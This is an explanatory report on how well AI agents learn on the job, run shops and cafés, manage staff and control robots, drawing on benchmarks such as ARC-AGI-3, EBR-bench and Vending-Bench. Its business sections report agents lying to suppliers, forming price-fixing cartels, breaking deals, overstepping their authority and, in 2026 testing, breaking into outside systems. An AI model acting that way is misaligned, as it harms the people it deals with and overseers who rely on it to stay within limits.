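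OpenAI's figures for different kinds of work are harder to reconcile with the explanation that agents do better when their work is easy to check. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The rate was only 25% for code that runs finished models. A program can test whether such code works and how fast it is, but it can't easily tell whether a summary is good. If ease of checking were all that mattered, the order of these success rates should be closer to the reverse.

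The coding tasks may have been harder. A mediocre summary may also get past a busy colleague, while everyone notices when a model stops responding. In that case, the scores for communication are high partly because people check it so little. TechRadar reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

There is less support for the claim that AI improves faster at checkable work. Agents improved at about the same pace on METR's messier tasks as on its tidy ones. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary results from workers' evaluations of AI on more than 3,000 tasks from across the labour market. The results fit a broad, gradual rise better than sudden jumps in a few areas. Scores on the Remote Labor Index have also risen quickly, even though people judge the work.

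Money could produce much the same pattern as checkability. Ho notes that the United States has about 1.7 million software engineers, with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 people in writing jobs, who earn roughly half as much. AI companies therefore have good reason to work hardest on code, whether or not a program can check it. Ho thinks both causes will hold writing back. If money matters more, companies will pay experts to grade work in law and finance, and AI should improve quickly in those fields even though the work is hard to check.

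Another way to close the gap would be to build an AI reviewer that reliably tells good research from bad, because companies could then train agents on its scores. The shadow evaluation doesn't show whether its reviewers can do this. They kept rejecting papers that the experts also rejected, but both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A better test would mix strong and weak papers that the reviewers could not have seen before. If a reviewer consistently overlooked some kind of flaw, training on its scores would teach agents to write papers with that flaw.

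## Learning a new task while doing it

A new writer at Epoch AI might also have needed 40 comments from Anson Ho on a first article, but would probably need fewer on the second. Comments to an AI agent usually improve only the current draft, if they help at all. This difference matters because employers often hire people who can't yet do the job and expect them to be able to do it in six months.

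### What a new employee has learned by June

Nadia joins a furniture firm in January to answer complaints. On her first morning, a customer named Mr Hale sends four emails about a cracked table. By the third, she realizes that he wants a table he can use for a dinner on Saturday, not a refund, and she replies accordingly. That evening she writes in a notebook that the autumn batch of tables cracks at one joint, and that her manager approves any repair under £80. By June she rarely opens the notebook. She can tell from the second line of an email who will settle for an apology, though she can't fully explain how.

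An agent at the same desk can work out what Mr Hale wants in much the same way, because the model rereads the whole conversation at each step. Researchers call this in-context learning. It works immediately but doesn't change the model, so when the session ends, the agent loses what it worked out. It may lose some details earlier if the harness summarises the older text (known as compaction) and the summary leaves them out.

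The harness can also let the agent keep notes, usually in a folder of text files that it reads at the start of the next session. The agent still loses anything it didn't think was worth writing down, and a note doesn't help if the agent fails to look it up at the right moment.

By June, Nadia knows things without checking her notebook. The closest equivalent for an agent is a change in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A lesson in the weights takes up no room in the conversation, and the agent doesn't have to look it up. But developers normally do this training before they release a model, so the agent has the same weights in June as in January unless the firm has switched models. Training on a handful of new examples may have little effect, or may damage other skills.

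Continual learning means lasting improvement from experience gained after training. An AI agent can improve this way by keeping good notes, without any change to its weights. People disagree about how much of what Nadia knows by June could be written down in such notes.

### The argument that agents can't replace employees

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post and help write essays. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), he rates them five out of ten at these jobs. That would be a decent start for a new editor, but he found no way to give the models the kind of feedback that helps an editor improve.

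Patel has seen models learn within a session. When he writes an essay with a model, its first few suggestions are bad, so he rewrites a paragraph himself and shows it the result, after which the next suggestion can be good. By the end of the session, the model has lost what it learned about his style. Compaction can cause a similar loss sooner. Claude Code often reversed an improvement that it and Patel had worked hard on, because the compaction summary left out why they had made it.

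He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil a single attempt and then handing written instructions to the next pupil. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because playing an instrument depends on breath and fingers in a way that answering complaints does not. His own editors are a better example. They became very good by noticing many small things about what his audience likes, without anyone designing a training exercise for each one.

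Patel concluded that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had argued on Patel's podcast that companies could collect enough data on office tasks to automate them within five years, even if progress stalled. Which of them is right depends on how much of a job is the same everywhere. Records from a thousand complaints desks would teach a model to write a tactful refund letter, but they wouldn't show which of this firm's tables crack.

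Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judges agents by a similar standard. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, quotes his advice to think of an agent "almost like an employee or an intern". By that standard, Karpathy expects the "year of agents" to take more like a decade. According to the summary of the interview itself, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he also thinks language models can't learn as people do because of model collapse, the loss of variety that occurs when a model trains on its own output. If he is right, an agent can't simply write up each day's lessons and train on them every night, because its output would gradually become less varied.

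### Longer contexts, better notes and newer models

Miessler replies in *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI* that Patel met limits that exist only for people who don't use the tools fully, and that a hundred hours of tinkering isn't much. Patel's evidence is one person's experience with mid-2025 models. There is also good evidence that the software around the model matters. Karten's *Continual Harness* compares two agents that update their own skills as they work, using the same model on the same set of unfamiliar games. One scored 20.54% at a cost of $774, and the other scored 8.25% at $5,674.

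A longer context lets an agent work for longer before it has to summarise anything, but it doesn't reliably help. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a test in which agents play the same board game repeatedly, compared compaction (summarising the context) at 250,000 tokens with compaction near each model's limit. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower with the earlier compaction, but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher. Epoch AI found that only the Fable models benefit significantly from the longer context.

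Frequent retraining is a different kind of answer, since an agent doesn't need to learn much on the job if a new model replaces it soon enough. Anthropic released two successors to Claude Fable 5 within five months of its launch in June 2026, so a firm could have upgraded its agent twice. Each new model might write better letters to people with cracked tables, but it would lack the information about the faulty joint unless its training had included the firm's own records or somebody had kept the notes.

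A firm can sometimes have a model trained further on the firm's own work. Patel objects that somebody would have to build practice tasks and a way to score them for each part of the job, whereas his editors could learn from a passing remark. He allows that a smarter model might one day set its own exercises, though he thinks that would be really hard. If it worked, an agent would have an advantage no employee has, because a model could pool what all its copies learn. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as a person.

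Since then, researchers have tried to measure learning directly rather than rely on anecdotes. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI brand Doubao, sets tasks that run for at least 12 hours, some for more than 72, with feedback along the way. Two other tests allow a closer comparison with people. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out something new within a session, and EBR-bench tests whether an agent improves with practice.

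### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

An ARC-AGI-3 game starts with a grid of coloured squares and no explanation. The player has to try moves, see what changes, guess the goal and then reach it, over several levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people solved every game in trials with about 500 members of the public, whom the organisers did not choose for their skill at puzzles.

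A player's ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how few moves they need compared with a human baseline, the median number of moves among people who completed the level. The median excludes people who gave up, so it is a fairly demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

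ARC Prize (2026) reported that frontier AI scored 0.26% when the benchmark launched on 25 March 2026, and a revision in April raised the best score to 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 raised the record to 30.2% later that month and solved five games that no model had solved before. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the same Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness.

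The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter adds the two settings that had helped GPT-5.6 Sol, retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
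| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra can therefore work out the rules of nearly all these games. Forgetting causes most of its losses in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scores 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference to how much of its own thinking the model could retain. That explanation is probably incomplete, because a model set to no reasoning should have little private thinking to retain, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points in the Provider Adapter. Better handling of the record of moves and results may account for much of the gain.

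Some researchers object that the top score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That is a good reason to use the Standard harness when comparing companies' models. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because people remember their reasons between moves and the adapter doesn't supply the rules of any game. With it, Astra learned faster than people did. At maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after AI could solve the games.

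Elaborate software can make up for a weaker model too. On 29 July, five weeks before Astra came out, a system called Tycho reached 100% on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. Its harness keeps one growing conversation per game and can have a second agent write a program that simulates the game's rules, which it tests before using it to plan. Tycho's developers reported the score themselves, on games anyone can study in advance, so it is weaker evidence than Astra's result on games ARC Prize does not publish.

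Scores from later models confirm that the benchmark is saturated. ARC Prize's *Results* for November list GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The same list has GPT-6 at 99.95%, not 62.7%, so these scores presumably used the providers' own context management. Cheaper models score far lower. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous benchmark in the series, which has no interactive games, but only 5.81% on ARC-AGI-3.

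ARC Prize does not regard any of this as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same move in the same position always has the same effect. Mr Hale, by contrast, might accept a repair one day and refuse the same offer the next. The Standard harness also keeps an agent's notes for only one game, so the benchmark measures how quickly an agent works something out, not whether it improves over time.

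### EBR-bench: the same game ten times

Earthborne Rangers is an obscure board game about exploring a wilderness, played almost entirely with cards. Epoch AI chose it because models were unlikely to have memorised it. Agents get the rules, a map and a folder for notes, and play the opening five days of the story repeatedly. They must discover the 21 scoring objectives themselves. In the standard version, an agent plays ten times and only the better of its last two games counts, so it can use the first eight to experiment.

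Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on 1 July. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about the same after up to 30 games as at the start, far below an expert's score of 20 objectives. Newer models did somewhat better than models from a year earlier, but only because they started higher.

The agents repeatedly chased objectives when they should have been dealing with threats. Threats in the game cause fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. An expert deals with threats early, loses about 0.6 cards a round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 cards a round and got fewer than eight rounds, while random play gives about five. The agents also tried few kinds of deck, although the best deck might score twice as much as the worst. When Epoch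 AI gave them an experienced player's advice, they gained only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so poor note-taking was not their only problem. A more detailed guide with step-by-step instructions later helped more.

Epoch AI then recruited 15 people and paid them $30 an hour to play under conditions close to the agents'. Thirteen finished. Some already knew the game. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives. In July and August, Epoch AI offered a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, which it labelled "better than AI".

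GPT-6 Astra overtook most of them within weeks. According to the October update listed on Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, it scored perfectly on over half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card that avoids the problems of fatigue and travel. The best human player had used the same card, as had earlier models, but none of those models had worked out how strong it was. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure learning across the whole game rather than the discovery of a single trick. It now reports that frontier models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best.

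A high score doesn't show that an agent has learned anything by playing. Suppose one agent achieves 12 objectives from its first game onward, and another improves from 7 to 12 with practice. Only the second has learned by playing, and it would be the safer choice for a job whose details aren't in any training data. Similarly, when Epoch AI reports that AI systems are "improving rapidly" at the card game Slay the Spire, it means that newer models win more often.

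Epoch AI isolates learning by comparing an agent's score after ten games with its score when it gets only two and has to do well immediately. In July the difference was around zero or negative. By October Claude Opus 5.5 had gained five objectives in one version of the test, and other leading models had gained two or three. Agents have begun to improve by using their own notes, without any change to their weights. Patel's claim that models are stuck with the abilities they start with is no longer quite true, at least for a card game with fixed rules.

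It is harder to say whether agents improve as much as people. Epoch AI measures human learning as the difference between a person's scores in the last two games and the first two, which may exaggerate it because people knew that the early games didn't count. The test may also understate what agents can do. Generality Labs, an outside auditor, found in July that agents' notes contained contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes, and suggested making the agents tidy their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers tidying notes part of the ability it is testing, but an employer could add a reminder to do it.

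Ten games would take an experienced player 20 to 40 hours, which is closer to Nadia's first week than to her first six months. Epoch AI also tried runs of 18 games, but stopped using them on 22 September because the extra practice made little difference. Opus 5.5, which has shown the largest gain so far, came out that same day, so the longer runs provide little evidence of whether it would have kept improving.

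## Running an operation for weeks among other people

People who run a shop, a charity or a small team pursue a standing goal, such as keeping the shop in profit, for weeks and with real money. Meanwhile, customers, suppliers and colleagues make requests, change their minds and occasionally lie. A customer may ask for a discount, for example, or claim that the boss has already agreed to one. Ten rounds of a card game also involve a great many decisions, but the player doesn't have to handle such requests and claims.

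Running an operation differs from completing one long project because the work has no end and keeps changing. A translator with a 600-page novel knows on the first day what she has to deliver, and the book stays the same while she works. If a shopkeeper's dairy closes on Tuesday, he needs another one by Wednesday, and he has to realize without being told that this is now his most urgent task. He also has to remember what he promised people, and turn some of them down without losing their business. An agent that failed at these things could go bankrupt even if it answered every email sensibly.

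### Project Vend

For about a month in spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the shop as a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack. Andon Labs' staff filled the fridge and also acted as the wholesaler without telling the agent.

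Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers of unusual items such as Dutch chocolate milk. But its customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, found that it would give in if they kept asking, and they talked it into discount codes and free items, including a tungsten cube. Its steepest loss came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them for less than they cost. It also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, Claudius said it would keep the request in mind.

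One employee asked Claudius why it gave staff 25% off when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. This is a small example of agents' difficulty with learning on the job.

Anthropic suspects that the model's training to be helpful caused much of this. Running the shop sometimes required saying no, but Claudius behaved more like a friend who wants to be nice.

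The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent could now always see what it had paid for its stock, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Anthropic also required it to look up both the price and the delivery date before quoting either, which was among the most effective changes. The agent's prices rose and its delivery times got longer, but both were now realistic.

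Giving Claudius an AI boss helped much less. The boss, Seymour Cash, cut discounts by about 80% and halved the number of giveaways, but it also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A separate agent that only designed and ordered merchandise did better, perhaps because it had a clear job of its own.

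It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the agent. The models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, and Anthropic acknowledges that its staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. But when Anthropic put a machine in the *Wall Street Journal* newsroom, reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the agent started with $1,000 and that its purchases included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

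A person would probably have caught on after the first free bottle of wine, though few real shopkeepers face a room full of journalists trying to ruin them. The agents often needed Anthropic's staff to rescue them from their customers, even in the second phase.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

Testing agents in real shops is slow and expensive, so Andon Labs also built a simulated business, *Vending-Bench 2*. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and moves stock from storage to the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The score is the bank balance at the end, averaged over five runs.

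On 23 September 2026, before November's models came out, GPT-6 Astra led with $15,515, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,182 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,937. Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had $8,018. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's balance. That estimate assumes good play, so it isn't a human baseline. An ordinary person might make much less, perhaps less than Astra.

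Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores, which have risen by about $822 a month. At that pace, the record would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000. But the line is a poor guide that far ahead. Less than two months after Opus 5 came out, Astra beat its score by over $4,300, a gain that would take about five months on the trend.

The simulation is much easier to run than a real shop. Its customers buy according to the day, the season, the weather and the price, so they can't persuade the agent that they are entitled to free goods. There are no employees or permits, and the rent is $2 a day. The agent also has an exact measure of success. A real owner wants to make a profit, keep the staff and stay out of court, and rarely says how to trade these goals off against each other.

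The benchmark scores only the bank balance, so it can reward conduct that would get a manager fired. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a rival had quoted a lower price, and it formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. When three models competed on the same street, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

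Models that behave better can earn less. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, but did so less than earlier models and also earned less. Dishonesty doesn't guarantee a high score, though, since Fable 5 was dishonest and was not in September's top ten.

### A shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm

In April 2026 Andon Labs moved on to full-sized businesses. It signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes how Luna, which runs on Claude models, handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers, while people greet customers and fill the shelves. Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

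After five months the shop had taken in about $20,000, and its balance was down to a little over $60,000. The AI had cost about $20,000, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The rent is $7,500 a month, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026), so five months of rent and AI come to about $57,500. If the revenue went into the same account, Luna spent only about $60,000 in total, which would leave almost nothing for stock and wages. Andon Labs is presumably paying some bills separately, in which case the real loss is larger than the $40,000 drop in the balance.

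Some of that might have happened under a human manager too. The rent alone was nearly twice the takings, and no human has tried to run the same shop on the same terms. But Luna also made choices that a competent shopkeeper would avoid, such as charging $48 for a history of the atomic bomb that normally sells for $25. A reporter who visited on a sunny afternoon found no other customers, though plenty of people walk past in that area.

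How much of the shop Luna runs is also debatable. One clerk told *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store himself and "there's an AI that has a checklist". Luna repeatedly mistook an electrical cover in photos of the floor for a loose coaster and asked staff to pick it up. Staff ignored some instructions that would have left the shop floor empty.

Andon Labs' Stockholm café opened the same month, run by an agent called Mona, which at first used Google's Gemini. Setup went well. Mona arranged electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the CVs, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

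The daily ordering went badly. Mona bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven until the staff explained that the eggs would probably explode, according to an Andon Labs post that Willison (2026) quotes. Mona also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Some days it bought too much bread, and on others it missed the bakery's deadline and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs' Hanna Petersson thought the agent forgot earlier orders once they had dropped out of its context window.

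Under Gemini 3.1 Pro, the café spent about $38,000 and took in $9,000, though part of the spending was on setup. ynet reports that Andon Labs then switched Mona to GPT-5.5, which monitored the finances more closely and began to cut the excessive orders. The choice of model matters, but no figures yet show whether the café can break even.

The café's record is almost the reverse of what the time-horizon measure would suggest. Getting a permit is a long, fiddly job, but it has a form to fill in and a definite end. Ordering bread takes two minutes, but it is hard to do every day, at the right time, and in an amount that depends on yesterday's sales and what is left in the cupboard.

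AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, gives agents more varied goals. Several agents, each with its own computer, share a group chat and work towards a goal for weeks while anyone can watch. In 2025 the first group raised about $2,000 for charity, and agents later organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. These results depended on strangers choosing to give money or turn up, but they are modest for weeks of work by several agents. A volunteer with a wide circle of friends could probably match them. The results are evidence of what agents could already do in 2025, but weaker evidence of what they can't do now, because today's models are much stronger.

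### Persuading people and managing them

AI can outperform human experts at persuading people, so the common explanation for failures like these, that only humans can deal with people, is wrong as a general claim. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

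An agent that beats professionals at persuasion has a serious social skill, because persuasion is a large part of selling, fundraising and negotiating. It can presumably tailor a good argument to a particular listener. But resisting persuasion is a different skill, and lacking it was Claudius' main weakness. An agent that sells well will still go broke running a shop if every customer can talk the price down.

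The study also leaves open how well agents manage relationships that last for months. One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, though other reports count the late shifts differently. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it. For months it only gave the employee warnings and extra training, until Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. It then recommended dismissal, with a final warning and a two-week improvement plan as an alternative, according to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*. People at Andon Labs made the decision and told the employee.

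Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner, and that agents often don't act unless prompted. The delay arguably reflects poor memory and initiative more than poor social skill. Once prompted, Luna handled the case reasonably, and its messages to staff were friendly. One worker called it a "decent manager" because it was flexible about time off. Petersson likes this kindness but notes that more ruthless models made more money in tests.

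Better memory and regular reminders might therefore fix a good deal. A harness could prompt the agent every Friday to compare the attendance record with the policy. Reminders are harder to write for problems nobody has anticipated, such as two colleagues who have stopped speaking to each other, or a usually prompt supplier who is suddenly vague about dates. None of these trials measured whether agents notice such things.

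### Staying within authority

Anyone who runs an operation for someone else has limits on what they may do. A buyer who is allowed to spend £500 but signs for £5,000 has done the job badly, even if the price was excellent. The owner can leave the buyer alone for a month only if the buyer stays within the limits without being checked, so keeping to them is part of the job, just as getting a good price is.

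Claudius broke its limits mostly through naivety. When someone reported thefts from the fridge, it tried to hire that person as a security officer at $10 an hour. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the pay was well below California's minimum wage. Claudius and its AI boss were also ready to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. According to etailment, Luna has had similar trouble with labour law, and Andon Labs has had to step in several times.

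More capable agents have overstepped in more serious ways. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had exceeded their authorised scope during testing and broken into outside organisations' systems, and OpenAI paused some of its training. These agents were doing technical tasks, not running shops, but an employer would have the same worry in either job. An agent that persistently pursues a goal may treat a restriction as an obstacle, and a more capable agent will find more ways around it.

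Tighter limits would prevent some of this. In Project Vend's second phase, the agent still had no access to a payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. That takes little work for one fridge, but in a business that places 50 orders a day, a member of staff would again be doing most of a buyer's job. An agent that asks permission for everything is safe but not much use, and Luna's months of inaction over the employee's lateness were a failure too. A good manager knows which decisions to take alone and which to bring to the owner, usually without a written rule for each case.

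## Physical work with hands and bodies

In every business that Andon Labs gave an agent to run, people still filled the fridge, stocked the shelves or made the sandwiches. These are embodied tasks, which require sensing and acting in the physical world through a body or machine. Specialised robots already do a few such tasks faster than people, but no robot can do the range of odd jobs that most adults do at home without much thought.

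### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but "difficult or impossible" to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This contrast became known as Moravec's paradox.

The usual explanation is that our ancestors evolved to see, move and grip things over millions of years, so these skills feel effortless, while algebra is recent and feels hard. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to automate. A plumber can easily explain which way to turn a nut, but probably not how she can tell that the spanner is about to slip.

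*Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), from Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for robots, attributes the paradox to a shortage of data. The web is full of worked equations, but nobody posts instructions for moving your arm while you scrub a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it but can't put it into words. This fits the evolutionary explanation, since the skills people never write down are mostly the ones they perform automatically. It is also more hopeful for robot makers, because they can collect the missing data.

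The evolutionary explanation fits poorly with the order in which machines have caught up. Moravec named perception and mobility as hard for machines, which have since become much better at both. Animals walked long before anybody used a key, yet robots walk well and use keys poorly. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, gives a simpler reason: moving around tolerates larger errors. A robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass.

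Moravec's paradox also depends on which tasks people choose as examples. Chess and laundry are memorable because the results surprised people. People rarely mention tasks that are easy for both humans and machines, such as lifting a heavy crate, or hard for both, such as forecasting next year's share prices. The paradox is a good reason to distrust intuition about what will be hard for machines, but it can't be used to predict which household job robots will learn next.

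### Changing a tap in an unfamiliar kitchen

A robot changing the kitchen tap in a flat it has never entered would need planning, perception, locomotion and manipulation. Robots are much better at some of these than others.

Planning is probably the easiest part for current AI. The robot has to shut off the water, open the old tap to drain it, disconnect the hoses, undo the nut that holds the tap to the sink, and then reverse these steps to fit the new tap. A language model can write this list and revise it if the shut-off valve is stuck. Figure, a company that makes humanoid robots, has connected OpenAI's models to its robots to help them track their progress through a job.

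AI models are good at recognising things that people can describe in words. They can usually identify a valve in a photo, although Luna, the shop agent in San Francisco, kept mistaking an electrical cover for a coaster. Physical Intelligence points out that these models learned to recognise images mostly from captions and labels. Captions don't record how far a rubber washer has been squashed, and the nut behind the sink may be out of sight.

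Locomotion is the most mature of the four. According to Rivière and Denain, robots already deliver restaurant food in several cities, carry goods around warehouses and inspect pipes underwater. New surroundings can still cause trouble. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes one company's robot that walked well on almost every floor until it met a very rough, high-friction carpet. The robot in the flat would probably reach the kitchen, but it would then have to get its arms into the cupboard.

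A robot replacing a tap would most likely fail at manipulation. It would have to hold the tap still with one hand while loosening a nut that may have rusted with the other, then start a flexible hose on its thread without crossing it. The nearest task in Rivière and Denain's review is connecting cables inside a computer case, which is also cramped and hard to see into. As of February 2026, no robot had attempted that whole task. One system had plugged in four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each, but the ports were easy to reach. The Chinese battery maker CATL claims 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that attach flexible cables to battery packs, but those packs are all the same, and sinks vary from flat to flat.

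### From camera images to movements

Most of the leading household robots run on a vision-language-action model, a language model that takes in pictures and that developers have trained further to produce movements. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* traces the design to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. In one test, researchers put a can of Coca-Cola near some photos of celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she wasn't in the robot's own training data. The model had learned from the web what she looks like and could connect that to an arm movement.

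The simulated robot in Stanford's BEHAVIOR challenge illustrates how such a model works. It has a wheeled base, a jointed torso, two arms with simple grippers, and cameras on its head and both wrists. At each step, the model receives the three camera images, the current position of every joint and an instruction such as "put the pie in the oven". It produces 23 numbers, which set the movement of the base (3), the torso (4), the two arms (7 each) and the grippers (1 each). The robot moves slightly, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

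This is much the same loop that let an office agent search for invoices, but timing matters far more. An office agent can take a minute between two spreadsheets without harm, but a glass can slip and hit the floor in half a second. Many robot models therefore produce a short batch of movements at once, so the arm can keep moving while the model computes the next batch.

Developers train such a model to predict the next movement in recordings of somebody doing the task. The best recordings come from remote operation, in which a person steers the robot's arms with hand controls. For the 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge, people recorded 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, totalling 1,950 hours, according to the organisers' page, BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026). That is about a year of full-time work for one person.

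The Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won the 2025 challenge, noted that the recorded demonstrations included only successes, so a model trained on them gets no examples of recovering from a mistake. A plumber who drops a nut can feel around for it and carry on. The team also found that many situations look identical on camera. A robot with no memory of its recent actions may be unable to tell from an image whether it has already shut a valve.

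Training in simulation is cheaper than training physical robots, because thousands of virtual robots can practise at once without breaking anything. But Rivière and Denain find that movement skills carry over from simulation to real robots more reliably than skills for handling objects. Developers also use recordings of people doing ordinary tasks, which are plentiful but don't show which signals a robot's motors would need. The robot maker 1X takes a related approach, deriving movements from a model that generates video.

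Broad training on robot data seems to matter a great deal. When Physical Intelligence trained its robot model on a set of new household tasks, the model succeeded 52% of the time on average. An ordinary vision-language model with the same extra training succeeded at none of the tasks.

### BEHAVIOR: a hundred simulated chores

The BEHAVIOR challenge is one of the better tests of whole household jobs, because outside researchers set the tasks and score the entries. Its 100 activities range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026), by one of the entrants, explains that a robot's score on each task, known as the Q-score, is the fraction of the task's conditions it meets. The robot must finish within one and a half times the average length of the human demonstrations.

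In 2025, when the challenge had 50 tasks and a looser time limit, the winning team had a Q-score of 0.26 on the hidden tests and fully completed 12.4% of them, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) reports that the third-placed team in November 2026 scored 0.596 and fully completed 39.6%. Half of the tasks were new in 2026, so the two years aren't strictly comparable. Still, progress has been rapid, with the full-completion rate roughly tripling in a year despite the tighter time limit.

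Results vary a lot from task to task. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another entrant's report, gives that entrant's own results on the public versions of the tasks. The system cooked a brisket in seven of ten attempts and failed every attempt at canning food. It met an average of 70% of the conditions for tidying a bathroom but finished the job in only two of ten attempts. It scored 0.65 on making pizza without ever completing the task, much like the office agents that meet most of a rubric but still leave something out.

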